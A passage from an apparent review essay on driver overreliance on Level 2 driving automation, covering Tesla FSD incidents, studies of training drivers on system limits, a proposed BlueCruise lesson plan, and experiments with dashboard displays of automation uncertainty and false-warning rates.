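The videos show that some drivers sleep at the wheel, but not how often, because people post what is startling and a few of the scenes may be staged. They also offer no good comparison with ordinary cars, because a sleeping driver in a car without automation usually leaves the road within seconds, before anyone in the next lane can film it. Eyewitness reports can be hard to confirm too. *Reports Of Tesla Driver Blissfully Asleep While Driving On I-70 In Colorado* (Fedore, 2026) describes a Tesla in which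 both the driver and the passenger appeared to be asleep, but state troopers could not find the car.

Official case counts have a similar weakness. Condon reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has opened 46 special investigations in the past decade into crashes that involved Tesla's driver assistance or self-driving software, including the one at the house in Katy. More than a dozen of those crashes were fatal. The agency chooses which crashes get a special investigation, so these cases help show what can go wrong but can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

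### Four causes of the same behaviour

A driver may fail to watch the road because of a mistaken belief about the car, habit, lack of sleep, or a reason they find good enough. These causes look the same from outside the car, and "overreliance" can describe all of them. Someone deciding what to tell drivers needs to know which cause is involved.

Information is well suited to correcting drivers' wrong beliefs, such as what they expect the car to do in fog. NHTSA is examining whether FSD, in about 3.2 million Teslas, can detect poor visibility and warn the driver early enough. Its analysis covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to Krishnamoorthi's office. A driver who expects an alert when visibility is too poor for the system will wait for a warning that may come too late. One sentence could correct that expectation, as long as the driver hears it before setting off and remembers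 it in fog.

A driver who correctly predicts that the car won't stop for a stationary vehicle may still look at a phone out of habit. Each glance away from the road that ends without trouble makes the next one a little easier, even if the driver's beliefs about the car stay the same. In a month-long study that IIHS published in 2020, people drove cars with driver assistance in their everyday lives. Those who had a Volvo with lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. The study did not track what they believed, so growing trust could explain part of the change.

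Information helps less here. It probably works best in the first few days, before the habit forms, which is also when trust rises fastest. Later reminders might help, particularly about limits the driver has not yet encountered, since those are the ones people forget. But hundreds of uneventful trips can weaken the effect of an occasional reminder.

A driver who has fallen asleep cannot use any information, but what the driver knew several hours earlier could still matter. According to IIHS's *Waking up to the risks of drowsy driving*, many people assume that loud music or an open window will keep them awake, but neither helps much, while a short nap can help. Telling people this might get more of them to stop at a rest area. A briefing that covers only sensors and software would leave it out, because it concerns the driver's limits rather than the car's.

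Drivers' beliefs about the car can make fatigue more dangerous. Eric Secrist, a Tesla driver from Wyoming, told Fedore about dozing off by accident: "It sees you dozing off, and it does wake you up." He may be right about his own experience, but a driver who counts on the car to wake them has less reason to pull over, and might start a trip they would otherwise have put off until morning.

Tesla has encouraged this way of thinking, if the reports are accurate. Krishnamoorthi's office cites a *Wired* article reporting that the company's cars began to display the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". This is hard to defend, because the message suggests using a system that needs supervision just when the car has detected that the driver is becoming less able to supervise. A tired person may well be safer with the software than without it, but the message should at least tell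 them to stop and rest.

Some drivers choose to accept the risk. Drivers told NBC News that they had got around Tesla's cabin camera by wearing sunglasses or blocking it. A person who covers the camera almost certainly knows that they are supposed to watch the road, but may still be wrong about how often their attention is needed.

That error can be large. If a driver uses the system that needs rescuing once per 5,000 km for 15,000 km a year, it will need help about three times a year. A driver who looks away a tenth of the time will miss about one of those occasions every three years. But if a few clean months have convinced them that the car fails only once per 50,000 km, they will expect to miss one every 33 years. Misses would be rarer than both estimates if the driver looks up more in bad conditions, as people did in the simulated rain. A choice based on the second estimate rests on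 a wrong belief, which information could change.

Older drivers may have better reasons than most to accept some risk. *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (Rose, 2026) reports that some use the technology to stay on the road longer, while safety experts warn that Tesla may be overselling what its cars can do. For an 89-year-old in rural Colorado, the alternative to FSD may be driving unaided with slower reactions, or not driving at all. Relying on the car could be sensible for such a person, but that depends on how well they can still supervise it, which they can't learn from a list of the car's limits.

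Some drivers will know the correct figures and still look away because the video is worth the risk to them. Their trust is already calibrated, so more information would not correct anything. But other people are also at risk. The three people who died in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes were all in other vehicles, and the driver of the Ford in Philadelphia had only minor injuries.

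## Teaching drivers the limits before they drive

A lesson before the first drive can correct an owner's wrong expectations of the car, provided the owner takes the lesson and remembers it. Most researchers have concentrated on how to deliver such lessons rather than what to teach, according to DeGuzman's (2023) doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*. They take the list of limits from an owner's manual, teach it by booklet, video or demonstration, and compare the results, but the choice of content may matter more.

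### Limits, mechanisms or responsibility

Knowing about a particular limit seems to help. In a 2015 simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, drivers who knew that adaptive cruise control does not react to stationary vehicles took over sooner when they came upon one. But drivers have many limits to learn. DeGuzman's training video about the systems in a 2021 Toyota Corolla included 20 situations in which the cruise control might not work and 21 for the lane keeping. Few people could recall all 41 after one viewing, and Beggiato and Krems found that drivers tend to forget problems they never encounter.

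The Warwick team preferred explaining how the system works to giving drivers bare rules, and such an explanation is supposed to avoid this problem. In 2019, Boelhouwer and colleagues taught people with no experience of driver assistance how the sensors work and how far they reach, then asked them to decide when they would have to take over. The people they taught did no better than others who had learned nothing about the system, probably because they struggled to remember the explanation and apply it while the traffic was changing. This is evidence against the idea that drivers can use what they know about the sensors to recognise hazards while driving, but explanations could still help before they set off.

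DeGuzman's alternative is to tell drivers less about the car and more about their own job, which is to watch the road at all times and not count on the car to avoid a collision. This advice covers limits that nobody has found yet and fits into a few sentences. But it gives drivers no reason to be more careful in one place than in another, so it could lower their trust without improving its resolution. It also applies only to driver assistance and would be wrong at Level 3.

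### Two eight-minute videos

DeGuzman and her supervisor, Birsen Donmez, compared a list of limits with a lesson on responsibility in an online study published in 2022. The study included 62 Canadian drivers, half of whom had used both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping at least five times, while the rest had never used either.

Both videos lasted about eight minutes and began by explaining the two systems and their sensors. The limitation-focused video then ran through the 41 situations, with three or four pictures on screen at a time. The responsibility-focused video showed only two. In one, a driver is looking at a phone when a slower car cuts in too close for the cruise control to brake in time. In the other, the car drifts out of its lane where the markings are missing. Each scene ends in a collision, then plays again with a driver who is watching the road and avoids the crash.

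Participants watched 16 dashcam clips before the video, straight after it, and at least four weeks later. Each time they said what they would do if they were using the two systems. Half the clips contained a reason to take over. The researchers used signal detection theory to measure separately how well participants distinguished these clips from the others and how ready they were to step in.

The inexperienced drivers got better at telling the clips apart and were still better at the follow-up. The experienced drivers did not change significantly. The results did not differ significantly between the two videos. Everyone watched a video, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same clips again. The two video groups also knew about equally many limits, but the researchers tested this only after the videos, so they cannot say how much either video taught. With about 30 people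 per video, they could have missed a modest difference.

In the Toronto study, the list made people more cautious at first. Immediately after the video, those who had seen it were more ready than the others to say they would take over, whether or not the clip called for it, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Warwick's low capability group reacted similarly, making more false presses after the briefing.

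The list also put some people off. Of the 16 inexperienced drivers who saw it, seven were less interested in using the systems afterwards, compared with about one in eight in the other groups, though the researchers' tests found no significant changes in interest. "There are just too many negative possibilities," one driver said. Two said they would not use the systems at all. This reluctance would be reasonable if the systems were bad, but it counts as disuse if they are fairly good.

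After the videos, about half of the people still said they would be more likely to do other things at the wheel with the systems on than without them. In interviews, 31% said they would now do this less, but nine people said they would do it more. One of the nine thought lane keeping gave "a larger margin for error" for sending a text. Two people who had seen the list said that knowing where the car would fail also helped them know where it would cope, and so when they could attend to something else. A Level 2 driver who thinks this way is more dangerous than before, even though their trust may have become better calibrated.

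The interviews give some support for explaining the sensors. When people in the responsibility group explained why they would cut down on distractions, seven mentioned how little the sensors can detect and only three mentioned the driver's role. In the limitation group, four said there were too many limits. People seem to have remembered the explanation of the sensors better when it wasn't followed by 41 examples.

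### The same lessons in a simulator

People's statements about what they will do are weak evidence, so DeGuzman then measured behaviour in a driving simulator. Of her 40 participants, 13 watched a revised version of the limitation video, 13 watched the responsibility video and 14 watched neither. All of them drove with an attention monitor, which showed a warning when they looked away from the road for three seconds and beeped after four. They could also do a word-matching task on a tablet beside the wheel, and were promised a bonus for doing it well. Each driver met eight incidents in which a vehicle ahead braked or another one cut in, and in half of them the cruise control could not brake hard enough.

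Before the incidents began to develop, the responsibility group made 75% fewer glances of three seconds or longer at the tablet than the untrained group, and 65% fewer than the limitation group. At 70 mph a car travels 94 metres in three seconds, about the stopping distance Britain's Highway Code gives for that speed. When people in the responsibility group took over, they also did so earlier than people in the other two groups, even in the braking incidents, which neither video had covered.

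These are the best results so far for teaching responsibility, but they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 65% figure runs from 4% to 87%. The earlier takeovers did not leave a measurably larger gap to the vehicle in front, and the whole experiment had only 16 collisions, too few to compare the groups. Everyone drove on the same day as the lesson, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

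DeGuzman suggests testing the lesson on responsibility together with some information about limits. A 2023 experiment by Zheng, Mason, Classen and Giang gives some reason to expect that this would not discourage people from using the automation. When they added the driver's role and responsibility to a basic lesson that already covered the limits, people used the cruise control more.

### What pilots learn

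Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than motorists. In 2019 Casner and Hutchins drew on pilot training to propose a minimum training standard for drivers. It has 26 elements in three categories: the automation, the driver and the driving task. Drivers would learn what the features do and how they work, and that people are bad at staying vigilant and tend to overestimate their own abilities. They would also learn that the car is not self-driving and that they "will likely be held responsible for whatever happens".

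Airlines began by adding text to the operating manuals. According to Casner and Hutchins, this did not work well, because pilots could hardly learn and remember so much and were unlikely to keep looking it up. Carmakers mostly still take this approach.

DeGuzman objects that pilots have to train to keep their jobs, while drivers do not have to take a course before switching on lane centring. At one minute per element, the minimum would take 26 minutes. A voluntary lesson has to be much shorter, but it should keep something from the category about the driver. Knowing that their attention will fade after an hour of uneventful motorway driving gives drivers a reason to take a break, which a list of sensor faults does not.

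### Manuals, dealers and trial and error

The American motoring organisation AAA (2025) advises drivers to read the manual to learn when, where and how to use their system. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2018 survey of people who had bought cars with driver assistance systems that were new at the time. The manual was their most common source of information, but fewer than half had consulted it, and only about one in ten had looked online. In focus groups reported by Lubkowski and colleagues (2021), drivers used the manual to look things up when they needed to, and some found it confusing because it didn't match the equipment on their car.

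More than three-quarters of the drivers in those focus groups had received some instruction from a dealer, but fewer than 17% described it as formal. A dealer's lesson also reaches only the buyer. A 2019 study found that in about two in five of the vehicles involved in fatal crashes in the United States, the driver was not the registered owner. Owners rejected the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff when Greatbatch and colleagues asked them about it, although they liked learning in the car itself.

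People mostly learn about vehicle automation by trial and error, and only a minority open the owner's manual. Trial and error works to a degree. In a 2022 study by Carney and colleagues, people who had owned a car with adaptive cruise control for six months knew more about it than untrained novices. But novices who had just had a lesson based on the manual knew more than the owners, and they took over faster in a simulator.

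DeGuzman's survey of owners and non-owners of adaptive cruise control is more discouraging. She scored how well people could tell true statements about the system from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Owners scored 0.62 and people who had never used it scored 0.59, a difference that could easily be chance. Owners were more likely to say that the system could do whatever the question described.

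Changing the format of the lesson has made little difference to what people learn. In 2019, Noble and colleagues found that videos on the car's own screen taught people no more about limits than the manual did. In the study that also tested the misleading name "AutonoDrive", Singer and Jenness found that people rated an on-road demonstration as more useful than a manual or a video but didn't clearly learn more from it. After the demonstration, they also kept their hands off the wheel for longer.

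Educators also choose when to teach drivers. *Consumer Education and Training for Vehicle Automation* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2024) describes a workshop where experts discussed reaching drivers at the point of sale and again at service appointments. By the time of a service appointment, an owner has used the system for months and may have picked up habits and false beliefs that the salesperson could not have foreseen.

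Public campaigns can reach people who don't yet have a car with automated features. PAVE UK, a partnership that educates the British public about self-driving vehicles, can teach the general lesson about responsibility by explaining the difference between a car that assists the driver and one that drives itself. But it can't teach everyone the same list of limits. The US National Academies point out in their guidance on driver-assistance education that the names and functions of these features vary between manufacturers and models, so information about specific limits has to come with the car.

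### More knowledge, but no better decisions

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, published two studies of training in May 2025. For one of them, *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance*, Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) ran two experiments at Pennsylvania State University, each with 60 people.

The first experiment compared training content across three groups of 20 drivers. Everyone watched a video on adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and a Level 2 system that combined cruise control with lane centring. It explained what each system does, how to switch it on and off, and where it may fail. One group's video also covered overtrust, fading awareness of the road and false assumptions. Another group got feedback on a quiz that everyone took before the video. Everyone then drove nine short scenarios in a simulator, with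 instructions to switch a system off when it reached its limits.

Knowledge rose in every group. The feedback group improved most, mainly on cruise control, where its score rose 29 percentage points, compared with 12 after the basic video and 11 with the extra material on drivers. But the quiz after the video repeated the earlier questions, and the feedback had included the correct answers, so some of the 29-point gain may reflect memory of the answers rather than understanding.

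In the simulator, all three groups made the correct decision between 68% and 72% of the time. The differences between scenarios were much larger. In heavy traffic, 98% of drivers switched the cruise control off, but only 43% did so for a dark tunnel. Where the lane lines had faded, 48% switched off lane keeping. On a motorway bend that the Level 2 system could handle, 58% left it on.

The study's design explains the low scores for the tunnel and the faded lines. Zhang and colleagues had programmed the systems to keep working in all the scenarios, so a driver who left lane keeping on saw nothing go wrong. Several participants said afterwards that this was why they had not intervened. Drivers on real roads face the same temptation to leave a system on while it seems to be working.

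The second experiment compared ways of delivering the lesson. Half of the participants were taught by video and half in a Hyundai on a one-mile test track. In each group, some only watched while others practised, by answering questions about clips in the video group and by driving in the car group. Zhang and colleagues report that the lesson in the car raised knowledge more, but only after adjusting for participants' initial knowledge and driving experience. Before the adjustment, the average gains were nearly identical, at 14.0 points for video and 14.3 in the car.

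Again, no version led to significantly better decisions. The people who had been in the Hyundai should have had an advantage on sharp bends, because the track had one and the simulator had two. With the Level 2 system on, 29 of these 30 people took over for the bend, compared with 23 of the 30 who had seen a video. With only the cruise control on, the figures were 18 and 19. The track experience may have helped only when the Level 2 system was on, or the better result may have been luck. Only 10 of the 60 participants responded correctly when a vehicle in front hid the lane line, which is an easy limit to overlook.

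There were 28 collisions in 540 trials. Twelve happened on the bend with cruise control, mostly because people did not anticipate the bend or expected the car to slow down for it. Eight happened in heavy traffic, where people switched the system off too late or were unsure whether the car would slow down.

Every participant in both experiments had some training, so the study cannot show whether training improves decisions. It compares one kind of lesson with another, and an untrained group might have done worse than all the trained ones. The results do show that a higher quiz score is a poor sign that a driver will act differently, so a dealer or carmaker who tests customers only with a quiz will not find out whether the lesson changed how they act.

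### A lesson that drivers actually took

Greatbatch and colleagues carried out the AAA Foundation's other study at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to find out which lessons drivers would take voluntarily. The 61 participants had little or no experience of Level 2 systems and thought they were there to evaluate a prototype electric car. The car was actually a Ford Mustang Mach-E with its badges covered, the same model as in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. The researchers had disabled BlueCruise, which left a system that requires hands on the wheel.

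Participants drove 107 miles, mostly on an interstate highway. The researchers asked them to use the system and mentioned that they could consult the training if they had questions, but didn't tell them to take it. Everyone had a short flip-book on the passenger seat. Thirty people could also watch a video on a tablet while parked. For the other 31, the tablet offered spoken lessons during the drive. At six quiet points on the route, a voice suggested this might be a good time to learn about the system, and the driver pressed a button to accept or decline. The six lessons lasted between 15 seconds and about a minute each and, like the video, contained about three minutes of material in total.

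More than 80% of those offered the spoken lessons completed most or all of them, and most appeared to pay attention. They were significantly more likely to report using their training than people offered the video or the flip-book. Afterwards, between 66% and 74% of participants said they would use each kind of training if they found it in a rental car. Stated willingness differed little between the kinds of training, so it seems a poor guide to which kind people would actually use.

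The spoken lessons may have done better than the video because the voice prompted drivers up to six times, while drivers had to start the video themselves. The comparison would have been fairer if the tablet had offered the video each time the driver parked or got in. The participants also faced a long, dull drive in a car full of cameras, which may have made them more cooperative than an owner driving to work.

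The researchers did not test whether participants learned anything. A lesson given while driving also takes some attention away from the road. The researchers managed this by choosing straight stretches with no merging traffic on a route they knew, but a carmaker would have to choose suitable stretches automatically on any road. Offering the lesson while the car is parked, on its screen or in a phone app, would avoid the problem. If the offer kept reappearing until the driver accepted, it might get much of the same response.

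### A lesson plan for BlueCruise

The following plan for first-time BlueCruise users combines a lesson on responsibility with three limits. Nobody has tested it as a whole. The 65 mph threshold comes from the NTSB's description of the cars in the 2024 crashes, so Ford would have to confirm it for each model and software version before using the lesson.

The car offers the lesson on its main screen while it is parked, and repeats the offer each time it starts until the driver takes it. The explanation lasts less than six minutes, the maximum DeGuzman cites for keeping students' attention on an educational video. It starts with the driver's job: "BlueCruise steers and controls your speed. You are still the driver, even when your hands are off the wheel, and you must watch the road the whole time." A short scene shows a driver glancing at a phone and hitting a stopped car, then the same drive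 with the driver looking ahead.

The three limits were chosen because each can cause a serious crash, may come without a warning, and has a sign the driver can see through the windscreen.

| Limit | Reason to give | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 65 mph, the car will not slow down for a vehicle that was already stopped when the sensors found it. | From far away, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car. Ford wanted to avoid needless braking at speed. | Look well ahead. If you see hazard lights or a queue, brake yourself. |
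| The car may not brake in time when another vehicle cuts in close. | The cruise control can brake only so hard, and a close cut-in leaves it little room. | If a car beside you is catching up with a slow lorry, get ready to brake. |
| The car may drift where lane lines are faint, missing or hidden. | The camera needs to see the lines to keep the car between them. | Take the wheel before you reach roadworks or a worn stretch of road. |

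Cut-ins and lane centring are weak points of driver assistance in general, and AAA asked carmakers in 2025 to improve both. Ford would have to test how BlueCruise handles them. Knowing the reason for the third limit should also help drivers with cases that the lesson leaves out, such as snow on the road or a lorry covering the line, which nearly everyone missed in Pennsylvania. Drivers can look up the remaining limits in the manual.

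Practice begins in the parked car, where the driver finds the button that switches the system on and off and learns to tell the icon for hands-free driving from the one that means hands must stay on the wheel. On the first motorway trip, in light traffic, the driver takes over several times when nothing is wrong, sometimes by braking and sometimes by steering. Approaching a stopped car at 70 mph is too dangerous to practise on the road, so the driver rehearses it on the screen, watching a view through the windscreen and tapping when they would brake.

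The check uses eight new clips. In four of them the driver has to take over, and in the other four the driver only has to keep watching. One pair tests whether the driver has understood the first limit. In one clip, the car ahead slows to a halt after BlueCruise has been following it, and in the other, a stopped car comes into view while the driver's car is travelling at 70 mph. To pass, the driver must take over in all four clips that require it and leave the system on in at least three of the others. A person who takes over every time fails, and one who guesses has about a 2% chance of passing. The screen explains each mistake, and a second attempt uses different clips so nobody can pass by remembering the answers.

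There is also one question without a clip: "You have used BlueCruise for a month and it has never failed. What does this tell you about how it will react to a stopped car at 70 mph?" The right answer is "almost nothing", unless the driver has encountered that situation while using BlueCruise.

A month later, while parked, the car offers two more clips, both about stopped vehicles, the limit drivers are least likely to have encountered. If a software update changes one of the three limits, the car offers that part of the lesson again, with the old rule next to the new one.

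## Showing the limits while the car is driving

Drivers may forget BlueCruise's limits in the months after learning them. Displays, sounds and vibrations can provide this information when drivers need it. The Warwick team expected this dynamic knowledge to improve trust with the system more than a briefing would. But a display can only show what the car's software has determined, and the software usually does not detect that it has missed a hazard.

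### What the car has to work out first

| Message to the driver | What the car needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which mode is on | The state of its own controls | Drivers may not notice a change |
| What it has detected | The objects and lane lines it already uses to drive | The driver has to spot what is missing |
| How certain it is | An estimate of how likely it is to fail here | The estimate may be wrong too |
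| What it will do next | Its planned path and speed | The plan may rest on a misread scene |
| When it will leave its ODD | Its position, a map and weather measurements | Some changes, such as sudden fog, are hard to forecast |
| That the driver must take over | Early detection of a failure or boundary | Undetected failures produce no request |

Drivers can get confused even about which mode the car is in. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* (Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues, 2023) simulated a Level 2 car whose lane centring switched off in sharp bends while the cruise control stayed on. Lane centring came back by itself when conditions allowed. A driver who noticed only that the car was holding its speed might not realise that nobody was steering.

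Showing what the car has detected lets the driver compare the screen with the road. *Detection of new in-path targets by drivers* describes three displays for a cruise control that works in stop-and-go traffic. All three showed the mode, but only one, which looked like a radar screen, also showed where the detected vehicles were. If the driver sees a stopped car ahead that such a screen doesn't show, the driver should brake. Noticing the difference requires looking at both the screen and the road, which is hard at 75 mph.

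The car's certainty about what it has detected is the hardest information to give drivers, because a camera that misses a red light in fog may produce the same output as one looking at a junction with no lights. The car can sometimes detect the error indirectly, for instance when its map records traffic lights where the camera has found none. In the experiments below, researchers avoided the problem by controlling both the hazard and the display.

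Some limits are easier to predict. Lane centring can handle only so much sideways acceleration, which equals the square of the speed divided by the radius of the bend. Suppose the limit is 3 metres per second squared (an invented figure) and the map shows a bend with a radius of 186 metres. The system can then handle the bend at up to √(3 × 186), or 23.6 metres per second, which is 85 km/h. The car can therefore display a message to slow to 85 km/h well before the bend. Monsaingeon and colleagues' display gave this kind of advice.

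A takeover request has to come early because the driver has several things to do before acting. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues list looking back at the road, taking in the traffic and deciding what to do, and moving hands and feet to the controls. Some experiments give the request seven seconds before a collision, which is about 220 metres at 70 mph.

### Showing how close the limit is

A display can show a limit without any estimate of certainty. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006) describes a yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. The shape moved down as the gap to the car in front closed, and grew taller and wider as the driver approached that car faster. Fixed dashed lines marked the point beyond which the cruise control could not brake hard enough. In rain the yellow faded towards grey, and the shape froze whenever the sensor lost its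 signal.

Twenty-four people each took four 20-minute simulated drives, two with cruise control available. In heavy traffic, those with the display relied on the cruise control more appropriately and switched it off before it reached its limit. When the braking limit was exceeded, they braked faster and more consistently, and none crashed.

The rival approach alerts drivers only when the automation needs help, to avoid distracting them the rest of the time. In *Keeping the driver in the loop* (2019), Seppelt and Lee compared the two approaches in a simulator study of 48 drivers. Drivers with continuous information relied on the cruise control more appropriately than those with warnings alone, acted before failures more often and understood the system better. A version that combined sound and pictures worked best. According to Monsaingeon and colleagues, the study also linked better understanding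 to higher trust.

This is good evidence for using a display that changes gradually when the car approaches a limit gradually. But the display depends on the car detecting the vehicle in front, so it might well have shown nothing for the stopped Honda on Interstate 10.

### Showing how uncertain the car is

In 2013 two teams tested displays that showed drivers when the automation was uncertain. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath had drivers in a simulator do other tasks while a highly automated car drove. In unclear situations, one group saw a schematic uncertain face on the instrument panel and the other did not. When the automation failed, drivers shown the symbol had more time left before a collision. They were also more aware of the situation, knew more about the car's fallibility and trusted the car more.

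Helldin and colleagues used seven bars, one for each level. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues report in *Automation Transparency* (2019) that drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them, but took over faster. That is close to ideal for Level 3 automation, but not for Level 2, where looking away is against the rules.

Takeovers improved in both studies, but the higher trust in Beller's fallible car does not by itself show that trust was well calibrated. Kunze and colleagues came closer to measuring calibration. Their 34 participants sat in a simulated Level 3 car on a British motorway for 20 minutes and did a visual search task on a tablet, while fog cut visibility to one of four levels between about 1,000 metres and 90. One group saw an animated heart on the instrument panel that beat 50 times a minute in clear air and 140 times in the thickest fog,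 and the other group had no such display. All participants had heard beforehand that the system could fail.

When drivers had the heartbeat display, their trust fell as the fog thickened, but without it their trust did not change with visibility, even though they could see the same fog through the windscreen. The display therefore improved the resolution of drivers' trust, meaning how closely trust varies with the car's capability.

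The drive ended with a takeover request seven seconds before the car would have hit a stopped vehicle. Drivers first touched the controls 2.1 seconds after the request with the display and 2.4 seconds without it, a difference that was not significant. But the closest they came to a collision was 2.8 seconds away with the display and 1.6 without, and the drivers with the display swerved less sharply. Drivers who had been watching the road because of the heartbeat seem to have made better use of the time after the request.

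Two things limit this result. The researchers tied the heartbeat to the visibility, so it was always right. The experiment therefore shows that people follow a perfect display, but not whether a real car could provide one. The researchers also did not compare the display with a sentence in the briefing saying that fog weakens the sensors. People who already knew this might have lowered their trust without any heartbeat.

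### Moving the display out of the way

Drivers who had the heartbeat display reported more effort and solved fewer search tasks, even in clear air. They spent about 12% of their time before the takeover request looking at the display, and several disliked having to check it constantly. An earlier study that Kunze and colleagues cite found that people who monitor such a display for a long time start to miss changes on it.

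Kunze's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving* (2019), replaced the heart with a strip of lights on top of the centre console and a vibrating seat, which drivers could notice without looking straight at them. Most people in an earlier study had struggled to distinguish gradual shades between green and red, so the strip changed in distinct steps. The design guidelines also called for a signal that colour-blind drivers could read and no more than three flashes a second, to avoid triggering photosensitive epilepsy.

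Twenty-four people tried both displays in similar foggy drives.

| Average per person | Light strip and seat | Heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Closest approach to a collision | 3.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Looking at the road, highest uncertainty | 45% | 32% |
| Looking at the display, highest uncertainty | 1% | 8% |
| Mental demand (7-point scale) | 3.1 | 5.3 |

All four differences are statistically significant, and 20 of the 24 participants preferred the lights. Trust fell by similar amounts with both displays as uncertainty rose, so the gain came from attention. Nobody drove without a display in this experiment, but the heartbeat display's 2.5 seconds is close to the 2.8 seconds in the first experiment, which suggests that the lights would also have been better than no display.

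Another way to keep drivers' eyes near the road is to show their non-driving task on a head-up display, in the direction of the traffic ahead. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) examines three ways of showing uncertainty to Level 3 users whose task appears on such a display.

### More trust, but little better driving

The 2023 experiment by Monsaingeon and colleagues is a harder test of such displays because people used them over three weeks in a Level 2 car. The 40 participants were aged 39 to 65 and already liked the idea of automation. All read a tutorial on the limits. Half then used an ordinary instrument panel, and the other half used one with a cloud that grew from yellow to red as a limit approached, a short message giving the cause and the action to take, sounds, and signals through the steering wheel. Two falling notes meant the driver had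 to steer, and three meant the driver had to control the speed as well.

The first and last drives each had 20 events, consisting of bends, traffic jams, missing road markings and fog. The automation switched off in four of them. The median rise in trust between these two drives was one point out of ten in the group with the full display and zero in the other group, a significant difference. Workload was also higher with the full display, at 21.6 against 16.2 on a scale up to 60.

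After the automation switched off, the full display improved driving only in fog, where people who had it stayed about 0.3 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres for the others. (One sentence in the paper reverses these two figures, but its table and conclusion match the order given here.) The display made no significant difference in bends, in traffic jams or where the lane markings had vanished.

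The display taught drivers more about the automation's limits in bends and traffic jams without improving their driving there, while in fog they drove better but had learned no more about the limits. Monsaingeon and colleagues explain this with Rasmussen's levels of behaviour. In their account, reading a message builds knowledge but takes attention, while a growing red cloud at the edge of vision can prompt a quick reaction without teaching anything. The timing fits this explanation, since messages stayed up for 20 seconds before bends but only 3 before fog. However, it is an explanation after the fact, and the fog result could be one chance difference among four comparisons.

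Even with the full display, drivers' knowledge was not always accurate. When asked whether the cruise control could brake to match any vehicle in front, whatever its speed, people with the full display averaged 3.8 out of 10 for accuracy and the others averaged 2.0. Both groups leaned towards the wrong answer, even though they had completed a tutorial and encountered the limit in the simulator.

The rise in trust is therefore hard to interpret as calibration. Participants rated their trust only once per drive, so the ratings cannot show whether it fell when a limit was near. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that information about the automation reassures drivers. That would help a carmaker sell the system, but it does not make drivers safer if they steer no better.

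### Explaining what the car does

*Look who's talking now* (2019), by Du, Haspiel and colleagues, tested when an automated car should explain the reasons for its actions. Thirty-two people each took four drives in a simulated Level 4 car, with three unexpected events on each drive, such as an oversized vehicle blocking the road. On one drive, a voice explained each action seven seconds beforehand, and on another, within a second afterwards. On a third, it gave the reason and asked for permission to act, and on the fourth, there was no explanation.

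People trusted the car most when it gave an explanation before the event. Together, though, the drives with an explanation before or after the event did not score significantly higher on trust than the drive without one (p = 0.482), so an explanation alone was not enough to raise trust. Anxiety and workload did not differ significantly between drives. When people ranked the four drives by trust, they put the car that asked permission about as high as the one that explained in advance, but they rated the car that asked permission as less intelligent.

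The car never failed, so every increase in trust was warranted, and the experiment could not show whether explanations would also raise trust in an unreliable car. Each kind of explanation was also paired with different events, so some of the difference between them may arise because a swerving vehicle is more alarming than a traffic report.

More information does not always help. Du and colleagues summarise a 2015 experiment by Koo and colleagues in which drivers heard what the car was doing, why it was doing it, or both. Drivers felt best when they heard only the reason, but they drove most safely when they heard both and least safely when they heard only what the car was doing. A designer who chose the message drivers liked best would therefore not have chosen the safest one.

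In two online video studies with 280 and 238 people, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) found that showing the car's planned path also increased trust, and that showing the predicted paths of other road users made people feel safer. Colour conveyed uncertainty best. As with the dashboard videos of Ma and colleagues, feeling safer is weak evidence that a viewer would notice a bad plan.

In these experiments, researchers wrote the messages in advance for known events. Language models can explain any event and answer the driver's questions about it, which makes inaccurate explanations a more serious problem. A model might produce "slowing for a pedestrian" because that is a common reason to slow, when the driving software had reacted to a shadow. The mistake would then increase the driver's trust in the car's ability to detect hazards.

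In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) write that an accident investigator needs an explanation to include what the vehicle observed and the rules and signs it acted on. A spoken explanation for a driver should draw on the same record. To test whether such explanations help drivers trust the car the right amount, researchers would have to include drives on which the car is about to make a mistake, give some people the true reason for what it is doing and others a plausible false one, and ask everyone to predict whether the car will cope.

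### Why most warnings will be false

A real uncertainty display, unlike the heartbeat, will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a car fails once per 1,000 km, and its display warns the driver before 95% of failures but also gives a false warning in 1% of the kilometres where nothing goes wrong. Over 1,000 km, the display gives on average 0.95 correct warnings and about 10 false ones (999 × 0.01). Only about 9% of its warnings are therefore correct (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 9.99)).

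The table gives this share for other cars and displays, all of which catch 95% of failures.

| | False warning in 1% of km | In 0.1% | In 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure per 1,000 km | 9% | 49% | 90% |
| One per 5,000 km | 2% | 16% | 66% |
| One per 50,000 km | 0.2% | 2% | 16% |

As a car's automation fails less often, its warnings become less believable unless false warnings become rarer at the same rate. Simulator experiments hide this because failures are common in them. In the 2023 experiment, the automation switched off in one event in five. At that rate, a display with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-warning rate would be right in 96% of its warnings. Kunze and colleagues' experiment also had frequent failures, with one in about 38 km of driving.

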